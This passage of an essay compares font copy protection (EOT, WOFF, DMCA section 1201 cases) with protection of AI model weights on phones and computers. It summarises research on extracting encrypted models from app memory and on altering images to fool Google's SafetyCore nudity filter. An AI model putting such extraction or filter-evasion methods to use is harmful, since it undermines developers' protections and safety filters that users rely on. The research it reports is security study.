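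By this stage the two sides agreed on nearly all the technical facts, including that EOT could not stop a determined person. They disagreed about how many people were less determined, and neither side produced figures. Baron also noticed that foundries had a reason to exaggerate when asked what they needed, because they were negotiating. He proposed instead that browsers support plain TrueType and OpenType files as an experiment, so that everyone could see how many foundries were willing to sell.

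### WOFF and the garden fence

The compromise came in the summer of 2009. W3C's *WOFF 1.0*, a retrospective on the format, describes two competing proposals. Jonathan Kew of Mozilla suggested a simple compressed wrapper for fonts. The type designers Tal Leming and Erik van Blokland suggested a format that listed the permitted websites and recorded the font's maker and licence. By August they had merged the two into a format soon renamed the Web Open Font Format (WOFF). It kept the compression and the licence information but, according to Mozilla, had no DRM and no label tying the font to a particular domain.

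*WOFF File Format 1.0* (Kew, Leming and van Blokland, 2012), the finished standard, does not hide the font. A tool compresses each table of the original file with zlib, a widely used method, and may add information about the designer and the licence. Decoding must reproduce a well-formed original font bit for bit. Browsers must not make the font available to other documents or programs, and operating systems should not treat WOFF files as installable fonts.

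*WOFF* (Daggett and Kew, 2009) explains why foundries agreed to such weak protection. Most had accepted that stronger protection was technically impossible, because users can copy any font that works on their computers. They had also accepted that browsers would not be "agents of license enforcement". They settled for a clear difference between web fonts and desktop fonts. People in the discussions compared it to a garden fence, which won't keep out a deliberate intruder but shows passers-by where the property begins.

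The fence and Phinney's traffic signal both rest on the assumption that most people will respect a boundary once they notice it. Van Kesteren (2010), a web-standards specialist who had some sympathy with defying the foundries, was surprised that rearranging a few bits made anyone more comfortable. He expected software to remove WOFF's limited protection before the standard was finished.

Whether WOFF counts as DRM depends on how broadly one defines the term. W3C calls the format entirely DRM-free, and a browser doesn't check for any permission inside a WOFF file when opening it. But foundries wanted the format partly because desktop computers wouldn't install it, which is a small technical limit on what the recipient can do. That limit seems closer to packaging than to a lock, and the format's ordinary compression was also useful for making files smaller.

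The participants later disagreed about why the talks had produced nothing stronger. Phinney, who had left Adobe by then, thought that foundries had wanted DRM and browser makers had refused anything that even slightly resembled it. Galineau (2010), a Microsoft engineer, replied that foundries had never worked out what they were asking for. Real DRM would have had to work in every browser and operating system, on phones as well as desktops. Someone would have had to pay for it, and he doubted that small foundries could. He thought many had assumed that browser makers would do all the work.

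Slye (2010), at Adobe, sided with Phinney. Some foundries had united behind a specific proposal, EOT, and browser developers had rejected it partly because they considered it DRM. He saw no reason why anyone would have designed a stronger scheme after that. Both accounts could be true. The browser developers' refusal explains why nobody estimated the cost of a stronger system, and Galineau's list of requirements suggests that the foundries wouldn't have liked the cost.

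### The same-origin rule

Foundries did get one restriction that browsers enforce. By default, a web page may use only fonts from its own origin, which roughly means the same website. When a page on site A links to a font on site B, the browser requests the font from B's server and sends A's origin with the request. The browser uses the font only if the server's reply includes a line that permits A or all sites. Otherwise, it shows the text in another typeface. Google's font service permits all sites.

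Firefox already restricted web fonts to the same origin by default before WOFF existed. In June 2009, Stachowiak (2009) asked in *Should we restrict Web Fonts to same-origin by default?* whether Apple's browser engine should do the same, since the rule might reassure foundries without introducing DRM. A group of foundries endorsed WOFF in a statement that Mozilla published, but made their support conditional on "default same-origin loading restrictions".

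A website could in principle do this job itself by checking which page requested the font. O'Callahan pointed out that many proxies and firewalls remove that information from requests, so the check would break fonts for legitimate visitors. Wilson added that few people would bother to set it up, and that he couldn't do so on his own blog's server. A developer in a later Mozilla discussion said the main reason for the rule was that foundries wanted fonts kept on the sites of the web authors using them, who had no easy and reliable way to do this without help from the browser.

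Van Kesteren objected to the same-origin rule for fonts because browsers had until then used such restrictions only to stop private information from leaking between sites, while any page could show an image from anywhere. In 2011, when Firefox 4 and Internet Explorer 9 were about to ship with the rule for WOFF, developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, resisted adopting it for that format alone.

The same-origin rule works rather well even though it runs on the visitor's computer, because the person it restrains is the owner of site A. He wants thousands of strangers to see his page in a font hosted on site B, and he has no control over their browsers. A visitor who wanted the font for himself could still get it, because site B sends it to any browser that requests it.

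The owner of site A can also copy the font to his own server. The browser then loads it because the page and the font come from the same site. But he is unlikely to do this by accident, and it leaves an unlicensed copy on a public website. Daggett and Kew suggested that foundries could mark the files they sold and search the web for copies.

### What happened to web fonts afterwards

Foundries began selling web fonts before the standard was complete. In 2010 W3C named FontShop and FontFont among the commercial sources of WOFF files and explained that the website's owner pays for the licence, not its readers. Lilley, W3C's technical lead for graphics, noted that year that vendors were licensing web fonts on different terms from desktop fonts, sometimes for the same typeface. Foundries were evidently willing to sell without a real lock, which fits Baron's suspicion that some would accept less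 than they had asked for.

W3C reports that the share of websites using web fonts rose from almost zero in 2011 to 80 per cent in 2020 and about 88 per cent in 2025. A second version of WOFF, with files up to 40 per cent smaller, has largely replaced the first. It uses the Monotype compression method that was once part of EOT and that Monotype now licenses free to everyone.

These figures are counts of websites, not sales, and they include free fonts as well as paid ones. They don't show whether foundries would have earned more with a stronger lock, or how many people copied fonts without paying. Better compression and support in every major browser would have made web fonts popular anyway.

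Foundries also had an advantage over sellers of music and films, because their paying customers on the web were website owners, not readers. O'Callahan argued in 2008 that big sites with money to lose mostly get their image licences right and would do the same with fonts. Biddle and colleagues similarly observed that companies in general mostly try to stay within the law. A company that uses a font without a licence also displays it on its own website, where the foundry can see it.

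## Can the law make up for a weak lock?

A foundry that finds an unlicensed font on a company's website can sue for copyright infringement. In the United States, it may also have a claim under Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which makes it illegal to break certain locks on copyrighted works. Congress added Section 1201 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998. It can apply even to someone who breaks a lock for an otherwise lawful purpose, and the lock doesn't have to be strong.

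### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 bans circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and it also bans tools for doing so. According to the text in Duke Law's casebook chapter *Anti-Circumvention*, circumventing includes descrambling or decrypting a work, or bypassing or removing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. The ban on tools covers any product or service, or part of one, whose main purpose is circumvention, that has little other commercial use, or that its seller markets for circumvention.

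Lawyers distinguish access controls from copy controls. A password on an online newspaper article is an access control, while a feature that lets subscribers read the article but not copy it is a copy control. *Prosecuting Intellectual Property Crimes*, the Department of Justice's manual for US prosecutors, explains that section 1201 bans tools for breaking either kind but bans the breaking itself only for access controls. Congress saw no need to ban breaking copy controls because copyright law already covered unlawful copying. Injured companies can sue under section 1201, but prosecutors must show that the offender acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

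Whether the law protects a weak lock depends largely on the word "effectively". Under the statute, a measure effectively controls access if people ordinarily need to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to access the work. A password meets this definition because readers have to type it in. The definition includes nothing about how hard the measure is to defeat.

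### Why the DVD lock counted

Eight film studios soon tested the definition on CSS, the weak scrambling system for DVDs. They sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a magazine for hackers, who had posted on his website Johansen's program for unscrambling DVDs. Corley's side argued that a cipher with a 40-bit key was too weak to control access effectively. The trial judge, Kaplan (2000), called this argument "indefensible as a matter of law" in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*. He found that CSS met the definition because playing a DVD required keys that people could lawfully get only through a licence or a licensed player. He reasoned that if the statute covered only unbreakable locks, it would protect only those that didn't need legal protection.

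The defendants also said that the program would help people play DVDs on Linux computers. Kaplan held that the ban on tools applied regardless of this motive. Section 1201 does have an exception for reverse engineering that makes programs work together, but Corley hadn't reverse-engineered anything, and he had offered the program to everyone. The program also ran on Windows, not Linux. Corley couldn't rely on fair use either, the rule that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as teaching and criticism. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2001.

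According to the Department of Justice, later courts held that CSS still counted as an access control after its keys were widely available online. A lock can therefore keep its legal protection after it stops working. But the studios' victory didn't make the keys secret again. Kaplan compared posting the program to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper. A bank can change its combination fairly cheaply, but replacing the DVD system might have made existing players obsolete.

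### Embedding bits in court

Agfa Monotype, a large font company, tried to use the same law to protect embedding bits, which do not scramble the font. In January 2002 it threatened a student, Tom Murphy, with liability under the DMCA, according to an account Devroye quotes in *Unintended Consequences*. Murphy had discovered that all of his own fonts, which he gave away, were marked as not allowing embedding, and in 1997 he had written a small free program, "embed", that changed the marking.

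Agfa Monotype argued, in a statement published in *Agfa replies to Politech on using DMCA to ban font editing tools* (McCullagh, 2002), that embedding bits were "obviously" a technological measure and that the program had no function except to alter them. It also doubted that font designers needed the program, since their ordinary tools let them choose the level of embedding. A reply on the Politech mailing list disputed this, because the controls in the font editor Fontographer offered only three values, one of them invalid. *Font Company Wielding DMCA Against Bit-Flipping* (Roundeye) quotes Murphy's own answer, that "embedding bits do nothing to keep consumers from copying fonts". He was right about the technology, but whether the bits legally counted as a technological measure remained an open question.

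Adobe brought the question closer to a ruling. Its Acrobat software puts fonts into PDF documents, and Princeton CITP's *Adobe Files DMCA Challenge* reported that it apparently didn't always obey the fonts' embedding bits. In September 2002, according to MacTech's *Adobe files suit to protect customers rights to use fonts* (2002), Adobe asked a federal court in San Jose to confirm that its contracts allowed customers to embed fonts from ITC, an Agfa Monotype subsidiary, and to declare that Acrobat didn't violate the DMCA. It also began an arbitration in London over Monotype's fonts. According to *Adobe Takes Font Partners to Court*, Adobe said its opponents had raised the DMCA only to gain leverage in the contract dispute.

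Princeton CITP noticed that Adobe was in an awkward position. A year earlier, Adobe had prompted the prosecution of Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had worked on software that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books. He spent several weeks in jail, according to *Unintended Consequences*, a list of DMCA disputes by the digital-rights group EFF. A jury acquitted his employer in December 2002.

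Agfa Monotype and ITC also sued Adobe in Illinois over about 3,300 copyrighted TrueType fonts. In *Agfa Monotype Corp. v. Adobe Systems, Inc.*, Leinenweber (2005) ruled that embedding bits do not effectively control access. His reasons, as quoted by the Department of Justice, were that the bits were neither secret nor hard to obtain. They were not encrypted, scrambled or authenticated, and a program needed no password or authorisation sequence to access them.

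The lack of any required step is the more convincing reason, because it follows the statute's definition. The point about secrecy is harder to reconcile with the DVD rulings, in which it didn't matter that the keys had spread online. Later in 2005, another judge in the same court found the font company Bitstream not liable on any of Monotype and ITC's claims, including one under the DMCA (St. Eve (2005), in *Monotype Imaging, Inc. v. Bitstream, Inc.*).

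A recent case about AI training follows similar reasoning. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files, which list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. In a ruling quoted in Goldman's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, the judge compared such a file to a sign asking people to "keep off the grass". Ziff Davis tried to amend its complaint, arguing that reputable companies set up their software to obey the files. In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein (2025) refused because a robots.txt file has no effect unless the software's maker chooses to follow it, so it doesn't control access. The same reasoning could apply to embedding bits.

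Trial judges made these decisions, so other courts don't have to follow them. Goldman also points out that the OpenAI ruling depends on the wording of section 1201 and leaves open whether robots.txt files matter under other laws.

### The scare over EOT

The 2005 ruling on embedding bits didn't settle the status of EOT, which could also scramble a font. Crossland (2008) argued in a May post to a W3C mailing list that the scrambling made EOT a legally protected measure. Stachowiak, at Apple, asked whether this could be true of XOR with a single published byte, and whether the XOR operator in the C programming language would then be a "circumvention device".

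Crossland replied that a scheme doesn't need to qualify under the law to scare people. He gave the example of SunnComm, a maker of copy protection for music CDs. In 2003 it threatened to sue Halderman, then a graduate student, for revealing that people could defeat its system by holding down the Shift key. SunnComm soon backed down after public criticism, according to EFF. But when Halderman later found security flaws in the Sony-BMG discs, he delayed publishing them for several weeks while he consulted lawyers, and listeners' computers stayed exposed in the meantime.

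Daggett (2008), at Mozilla, was more concerned about the RootString, EOT's list of permitted websites. If it counted as an access control, browser makers might face lawsuits. He thought this was a bigger problem for open-source projects than for companies with closed software, because anyone could publish a modified version that ignored the list. Daggett thought reasonable people would not hold the organisation behind the project liable for that, but he had seen lawsuits in far less reasonable situations.

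Under the reasoning in the later cases, the XOR step looks more likely to qualify for legal protection than the RootString, because a browser can't skip it and still draw the font. Kaplan had already held that a lock can qualify even if it is weak. Browser makers' best defence would probably have been that they had permission, because Microsoft had published the method so that others could use it. The film studios, by contrast, released their keys only under licence.

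An ordinary browser also has many uses besides breaking font locks, which would help it under the ban on tools. But the statute also covers parts of products, so a small modification whose only function was to ignore a restriction would have been easier to challenge. No court appears to have ruled on EOT, and browser makers avoided the problem when they settled on WOFF, which has neither feature.

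### Would encrypting a model count?

An encrypted model file seems to fit the definition better than anything in EOT. A Core ML app, for example, must obtain and apply a secret key before it can read the weights. A user who controls the machine may be able to find that key, but the DVD rulings suggest that the lock would still have legal protection. Owning the phone might not help him either. The Department of Justice cites decisions holding that buying a DVD doesn't give the buyer the copyright owner's permission to decrypt it however he likes.

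| Measure | What a program must apply to open the work | Does it "effectively control access"? |
|---|---|---|
| DVD scrambling | Keys available under licence | Yes, according to several courts |
| Embedding bits | Nothing | No, according to a 2005 ruling |
| robots.txt | Nothing | No, according to two 2025 rulings |
| EOT, RootString | Nothing | Probably not, but apparently no ruling |
| EOT, XOR step | A published byte | Unclear, and apparently no ruling |
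| Encrypted model file | A secret key | Probably, but apparently no ruling |

A developer who left the weights readable and only checked for a licence would have a weaker case. In *Lexmark*, a dispute over printer cartridges, the manufacturer's printers refused to work with a cartridge that failed a check. The check restricted use of the program on the cartridge's chip, but an appeals court held that it didn't control access to the program, because the code was "freely readable", as the Department of Justice recounts.

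Even if the weights are encrypted, a court might not treat copying them as bypassing an access control, because the app decrypts the model with the developer's permission every time it runs. The court might instead see this as copying a work that the app had lawfully opened. Section 1201 doesn't ban the act of defeating a control that only restricts copying, so the difference could decide the case. The DVD rulings offer limited guidance, since some courts treated CSS as an access control and others as both an access control and a copy control.

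### Are weights a copyrighted work?

Section 1201 protects locks only on copyrighted works. It doesn't stop anyone from breaking a lock on a book of Shakespeare, an example from an earlier edition of the Department of Justice manual. If copyright doesn't cover weights, encrypting them may give a developer no protection under this law.

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that the law largely doesn't make up for a weak lock. Copyright protects expression but not procedures or methods of operation, and they describe weights as in effect the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs. A court could therefore regard weights as purely functional. They present this as their reading of unsettled law. They accept that a company might own its weights in some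 sense, but find it "far from clear" what legal rights would follow.

The foundries in the Adobe case at least had copyrighted fonts, but they lost because embedding bits weren't a lock. A model developer might have an effective lock on a file that copyright doesn't cover.

The type of output a model produces could also matter. The earlier edition of the Department of Justice manual warns prosecutors that courts are less likely to apply section 1201 to a program whose output is purely functional, such as one that opens a garage door or feeds paper through a printer. A small model that wakes a phone when it detects a particular phrase seems similar to the garage door opener. A chatbot's text seems closer to the film on a DVD, but Henderson and Lemley consider model outputs largely uncopyrightable as well. A developer could also argue that the lock protects the app's code, which has a stronger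 copyright claim. That argument would be more persuasive if the lock covered the code and not just the weights.

AI companies have recently been sued under section 1201. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) describes a series of these claims in AI copyright lawsuits, including one by the record company UMG against Suno, which makes a music generator. The cases concern how companies got their training data, but the rulings may also affect locked models. A broad reading of "access control" would help a developer whose weights someone had decrypted, but it would hurt the same developer if it had bypassed a website's restrictions to get training data.

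The US Copyright Office clarified that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. This removes some uncertainty for people who test AI systems, but it doesn't settle how far anyone may go in studying a locked model, because a researcher who decrypts a chatbot's weights may be in a different legal position from one who only asks it questions.

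### Trade secrets in customers' hands

Trade secret law, which doesn't depend on copyright, protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights on a well-guarded server plainly fit this description, and the company would have a clear claim against an employee who sold a copy or an intruder who stole one.

A phone's owner is a much less obvious target for a trade secret claim, because he already has the file and acquired it lawfully. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering is not an improper means of learning a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted the same year, allows people to observe, study, disassemble and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. Neither rule overrides the laws against breaking digital locks, so the same act could be legal under trade secret law but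 illegal under section 1201 if the weights were a copyrighted work.

Encryption would probably help a developer claim trade secret protection, since it is evidence of an effort to keep the weights secret. The developer might also argue that defeating encryption goes beyond ordinary reverse engineering, though no court appears to have decided this for on-device model weights. Once the weights are published and anybody can download them, they are hard to describe as a secret. The developer could still demand compensation from whoever leaked them unlawfully, but it would have trouble using trade secret law against people who came across them later.

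### What a licence adds

The EU's exception for people with a legal duty gives developers a reason to create such a duty in the licence by having users agree not to reverse-engineer the model. A user who breaks that agreement may be liable for breach of contract even if copyright doesn't protect the weights. Many AI companies already use such terms.

Such terms may well be unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley report that users violate them regularly. As of 2025, model creators had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. Suspending an account does little to stop someone who already has a working copy of an on-device model.

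Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law can also override state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Contract claims usually arise under state law, and Henderson and Lemley think recent decisions may undermine them for AI models. They expect clauses against building competing products to fare worse than clauses against harmful uses. The judge in the Ziff Davis case held that copyright law preempted the publisher's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). A claim for breach of contract is different, however, and courts disagree about how far preemption reaches.

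Henderson and Lemley largely accept this weakness. They argue that strong terms would discourage good-faith research, limit competition and give companies something like a copyright that Congress never granted. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, though they concede that this would leave developers with even fewer ways to prevent harmful misuse.

A licence is most useful against a company that has agreed to it and has money to lose. Adobe and its font suppliers had contracts, so they could argue in court about what those contracts allowed. A model's developer could similarly sue a rival that accepted the licence, extracted the weights and built them into a product. Someone who downloaded the same weights from a stranger would have no contract with the developer.

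## How well has encryption protected models on user devices?

The law gives developers limited help after a leak, so they have good reason to prevent the first extraction. The usual method is to encrypt the model file. Researchers have tested how well this works, mostly on Android apps with small models for tasks such as recognising faces.

### From the developer to the phone's memory

Apps differ in the details, but an encrypted model usually goes through these stages:

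| Stage | What happens | Weights on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | The developer converts the trained model into a format for phones and encrypts it | None yet |
| Delivery | The phone downloads the model, either inside the app or separately | Encrypted |
| Unlocking | The app fetches a key from a server or unpacks one that came with it, sometimes after checking a licence | Encrypted, but the key is there too |
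| Loading | The app decrypts the model into working memory | Readable |
| Running | The inference engine multiplies by the weights to compute answers | Readable |
| Closing | The app gives up the memory | Encrypted copy in storage |

The argument about font locks starts to apply when the key reaches the phone and applies fully once the app has decrypted the weights.

### The first large survey

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) was the first large study of how apps protect their models. It covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, of which 1,468 came with machine-learning models. Of these, 602 apps (41 per cent) did not encrypt their models, so anyone who downloaded and unpacked the app had the model.

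On Google Play, 26 per cent of machine-learning apps encrypted their models, compared with 66 per cent on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. The rate also varied with who made the model. Many apps contained face-recognition models from SenseTime, which sells them to app developers. More than 79 per cent of apps using SenseTime's software had encrypted models, compared with around 20 per cent of apps built on Google's free TensorFlow software.

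The researchers then tested the encryption by running 82 apps with apparently encrypted models on their own phones and searching memory for the decrypted models. They managed to get the AI feature working in 29 apps and recovered models from 18 of them. They report this as 66 per cent, although 18 out of 29 is 62 per cent.

Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One loan app encrypted each of its models, then encrypted them again as a bundle. The researchers still recovered the models, because the app had to decrypt them fully before using them. Most of the apps they opened also kept the decrypted model in memory longer than necessary. Developers could shorten this exposure by erasing the model sooner, but they could not eliminate it.

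Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, to find out what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled attacker could do, and allowed two hours per app. Some apps took less than an hour. At the time, one supplier charged between 50,000 and 200,000 dollars a year for a licence to use its face-recognition software offline. A dishonest company could save enough to cover the cost of extraction by itself, whereas people avoiding a 200-dollar font licence would need to share that cost. The company would still have to work out how to use the model, but Sun and colleagues judged that more than 81 per cent of the apps contained models an attacker could use directly.

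One extraction could also affect many apps, because developers often bought the same model from the same supplier. The 18 successful extractions involved models and protection that appeared in 347 apps. One encrypted model for liveness detection, which checks that a real person and not a photograph is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps.

### What the sample could not show

The 62 per cent figure cannot be generalised to all encrypted apps, because the researchers gave priority to apps whose models looked easy to extract and, among the Chinese apps, to popular models. They could not reach a working AI feature in 53 of the 82 apps, often because the app required a local phone number or bank account, so the figure excludes those apps. The true rate might be lower, since the selection favoured easy cases, or higher, since a more skilled attacker might have recovered the 11 models that the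 researchers could not.

The survey also covered only Android, and it counted a model as protected only if the developer had encrypted it. It could not include models that apps downloaded after installation. At least 109 apps contained machine-learning software but no model, which suggests they downloaded their models later. The recovered models were small. The largest the researchers list was 20 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs.

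Sun and colleagues told 12 major companies about their findings, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak. Another was waiting for hardware that could keep its models secret. A third assumed that malicious users might eventually get some of the model's data, but not in a form they could use.

### Did later researchers find the same?

In *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey with about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found around 16,500 models, many of them duplicates. About 49 per cent of the models had no protection, or 34 per cent counting each distinct model once.

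These figures count models, so they aren't directly comparable with the 41 per cent of apps in the earlier survey. That survey found 4,254 of 6,522 models unprotected, or about 65 per cent. The unprotected share is lower in the newer collection, but the two groups collected their apps differently, so the difference may not reflect progress. Within the newer collection, the share rose between 2020 and 2023.

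Decryption time is a weak reason to leave a small model unencrypted. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model in about 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. They suspect that developers lack suitable tools, because most available tools work only with one company's products or one kind of AI software. Academic researchers had concentrated on TensorFlow, which accounted for only about 7 per cent of the models in the collection.

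The group had much less success when they tried to repeat Sun and colleagues' extractions. They found only 27 distinct encrypted models in formats that the earlier software could handle, chose ten at random, and recovered no complete and usable model from any of them. The software couldn't inspect some apps, while others never ran their AI features or required foreign phone numbers or bank accounts. The software also had difficulty identifying where a model began and ended in memory.

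Nayan and colleagues call this a gap between research and practice, and it affected defences as well as attacks. They gave two graduate students up to a week to get each published project working, and many projects failed because of missing code, dead links or old hardware. A method that succeeds on the examples in a paper may need much more work to succeed on an ordinary app.

The ten failures are weak evidence that encryption itself worked, because an app that won't start without a bank account will stop a graduate student in another country but not a local customer. In the same year, *DEMISTIFY* (Ren et al., 2024) presented an automated tool for finding and reusing models in apps, and concluded that developers' protections were still insufficient.

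Huang and colleagues distinguish between reaching a model and recovering it. A user can reach a model stored on their phone but may still fail to reconstruct a complete file that works elsewhere. If developers have written their own encryption, an attacker has to study each app separately, and this is probably encryption's main benefit. Nayan and colleagues judge even traditional encryption highly effective against large-scale extraction, since nobody can simply download thousands of apps and collect the models inside. Encryption gives much less assurance to a developer with one valuable model, because an attacker might spend months on that app alone.

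### Apple's encryption for Core ML

Most of this evidence comes from Android, where app developers and their suppliers often had to devise their own protection. Apple offers developers a ready-made system for protecting models that run in Core ML. In January 2026, security consultant Dawid Pastuszak described how the system worked and tried to get past it (Pastuszak 2026, *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*).

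Apple's development software encrypts the model with AES, a standard modern cipher, using a 128-bit key. The key is as long as the number that scrambles fonts in Word documents, but Apple keeps it on a server rather than in the file and sends it to the phone when the app first runs. On the phone, Apple's DRM system, FairPlay, handles the key and decrypts the model. Apple has heavily obfuscated FairPlay to make it hard for outsiders to follow what it does.

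Pastuszak didn't manage to recover the key, so he couldn't decrypt the model file, even though he had worked out much of how Apple had prepared it. Instead, he took control of the running app on his own device, which let him feed the model inputs of his choice and get its predictions back. He called the method ugly, but it allowed him to use someone else's encrypted model without the key.

This result is better for the developer than those from the 18 Android apps, but it comes from only one person's attempt. Pastuszak focused on the key and on using the model, so his failure doesn't show how hard it would be to copy the weights after FairPlay decrypts them. Apple may also change the system. In June 2026 it announced a successor to Core ML, according to InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026).

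Strong protection on the iPhone may also be of little use if a developer ships a similar model in a less protected Android app. Huang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers attacked the models in iPhone apps by using the Android versions of those apps as stand-ins.

### Copying a model and using it in place

Pastuszak used the model in place, getting answers from it while it stayed inside the app. Someone who copies a model has the weights and can run them on any suitable machine, study them, train them further or give them to other people.

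Font foundries made a similar distinction. They were fairly relaxed about readers typing their own words in an editable document's font, and worried mainly about people installing the font to use elsewhere.

Model developers may have similar priorities. Someone who uses a model inside its app, without extracting it, still depends on the app and on a phone that can run it, and an update may break their method. They can't read the weights to learn how the model works or publish the model, whereas one extracted copy could serve thousands of people. Keeping the weights in the app would be very valuable to a company that fears a rival will take its model and build a product on it.

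Using a model in place, without extracting its weights, can still do damage. If an app charges for each answer or limits what people may ask, a user who controls the inputs may be able to avoid paying or get around the limits. He can also train an imitation on the model's answers.

Some defences work only against copying a model into another app. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a research tool that changes a model so that it gives useful answers only with a key tied to one app. EPUB's font scrambling ties a font to one book in much the same way. MMGuard worked automatically with 37 of the 43 apps tested and added about 0.45 seconds to their start-up time. However, the code that checks the app runs on the user's phone, where they can study or change it, and a user who leaves the model in its original app already has the right key.

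### When someone copies a safety filter

Copying a font mostly costs the foundry money, but copying a model can also put people who rely on it for protection at risk. In Sun and colleagues' survey, 872 apps used liveness detection, and more than 100 used on-device models for banking or loans. Someone who has copied such a model can try to fool it on their own computer as often as they like, without the bank seeing the failed attempts.

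In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) demonstrated the problem on SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024 to recognise sensitive images for other apps. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that seem to contain nudity and to warn the recipient.

The researchers found the model unencrypted among the service's files on a Pixel 6 and made a working copy. Having the weights makes it easier to fool the model. During training, a developer calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors, then adjusts the weights to reduce them. An attacker with a copy can keep the weights fixed and do the same calculation for the pixels of a picture, to learn which tiny changes would push the model towards a wrong answer.

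Guyomard and colleagues altered three harmless pictures in this way. People could hardly see the changes, but Google Messages blurred all three pictures and warned that they might be explicit. The researchers report that the same method can keep the filter from flagging explicit pictures, though for ethical reasons they didn't show examples. According to them, all Android devices shared the same model, so an attacker could prepare a picture on his own phone and send it to someone else's. They also tried to reconstruct the kinds of images the model was trained on, and failed.

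Google hadn't encrypted this model, so the case can't show how well encryption works. Guyomard and colleagues argue that encryption wouldn't have been enough, since a person with full control of a device can intercept the model as the app loads it. Their argument agrees with what Sun and colleagues found, but they did not have to test it on SafetyCore. All three authors work for Skyld AI, which sells protection for AI models, so they have a commercial interest in convincing developers that ordinary encryption is too weak. The blurred pictures are good evidence despite that interest.

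Keeping the weights secret would have made this attack harder, but it wouldn't have made the filter safe. Huang and colleagues describe researchers who fooled apps without copying their models. Some trained a substitute on an app's answers and found that altered pictures that fooled the substitute also fooled the original. Another group did examine the apps' models, but it developed its attacks using similar models that anyone could download, and succeeded against 38 of 53 apps. A developer of a safety filter therefore has to make the model itself harder to fool. Replacing the model regularly may also help. Guyomard and colleagues expect that altered pictures may stop working when the model changes.

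### Language models on phones and computers

The language models that Google, Apple and Microsoft now install on people's devices are far larger than any model in these surveys. According to Huang and colleagues, research on the security of on-device AI has concentrated on models that process images. The recovery rates for face-recognition apps are therefore a poor guide to how well the large language models are protected. Publicly, the three companies mostly explain how they deliver these models and how developers can use them.

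Google's Gemini Nano comes with the Chrome browser on many desktop computers. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome downloaded it without asking. A reporter found a file of just over 4 gigabytes in a normally hidden folder on his own Mac, as he describes in Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. Google replied that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and that the model powers features such as scam detection. Chrome looks for a newer version of the model each time the browser starts, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*.

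The file's size and location don't show whether Google has encrypted the weights in it. The inference engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome is open source, according to Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*. Like the makers of open-source browsers, Google could not hide a key in open-source code and would have to put it in some other part of the software.

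Phi Silica is a Microsoft model included in Windows on Copilot+ PCs, a line of computers with a chip for AI. In *Get started with Phi Silica*, Microsoft invites developers to use the model in their own apps through functions that Windows provides. Any developer who follows Microsoft's rules can send the model prompts and get answers, while the weights stay where Windows put them. Pastuszak had to force an iPhone app to allow this kind of use, but Windows offers it as an ordinary feature. Apple and Google offer similar access to their models. Companies mostly want developers to use models of this kind in place, so a lock would mainly have to prevent copying.

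Apple delivers parts of Apple Intelligence in sealed disk images called cryptexes, which the operating system attaches to its own files, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Boot disk structure in macOS, iOS and iPadOS, and AI cryptexes* (2025). One cryptex that a Mac owner listed on Apple's support forum, in *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence* (2025), took up 1.5 gigabytes and was apparently for the language model with 3 billion weights. The seal protects the owner from a tampered model by letting the computer detect changes, but it doesn't by itself stop anyone from reading the contents.

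Apple also gave some outside developers a version of the model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for teaching the on-device language model new skills. The toolkit included the files needed to run the base model and worked on a Mac or on a Linux computer with a suitable graphics chip. To download it, developers had to belong to Apple's developer programme and accept the toolkit's terms. Apple had less reason to stop these developers from reading the weights than to control how they used them, and it relied on a contract to control that use. The last version of the toolkit worked with version 26 of Apple's operating systems and is not compatible with version 27.

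## How much does obfuscating the model add?

Anyone who gets past a model's encryption finds the original weights in a familiar format. Obfuscation rewrites the model so that it gives the same answers but is harder to recognise, copy or reuse. A developer can usually do this without retraining the model or using special hardware.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* that only 10.63 per cent of the models in the iPhone apps they studied were obfuscated. They recommended obfuscation because the attacks known at the time had difficulty with obfuscated models.

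### Hiding what the file contains

An ordinary model file lists the layers in order, names each layer's operation, and stores the weights. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that disguises all of this in models for TensorFlow Lite, the phone version of Google's AI software, and builds a modified inference engine to run the disguised model.

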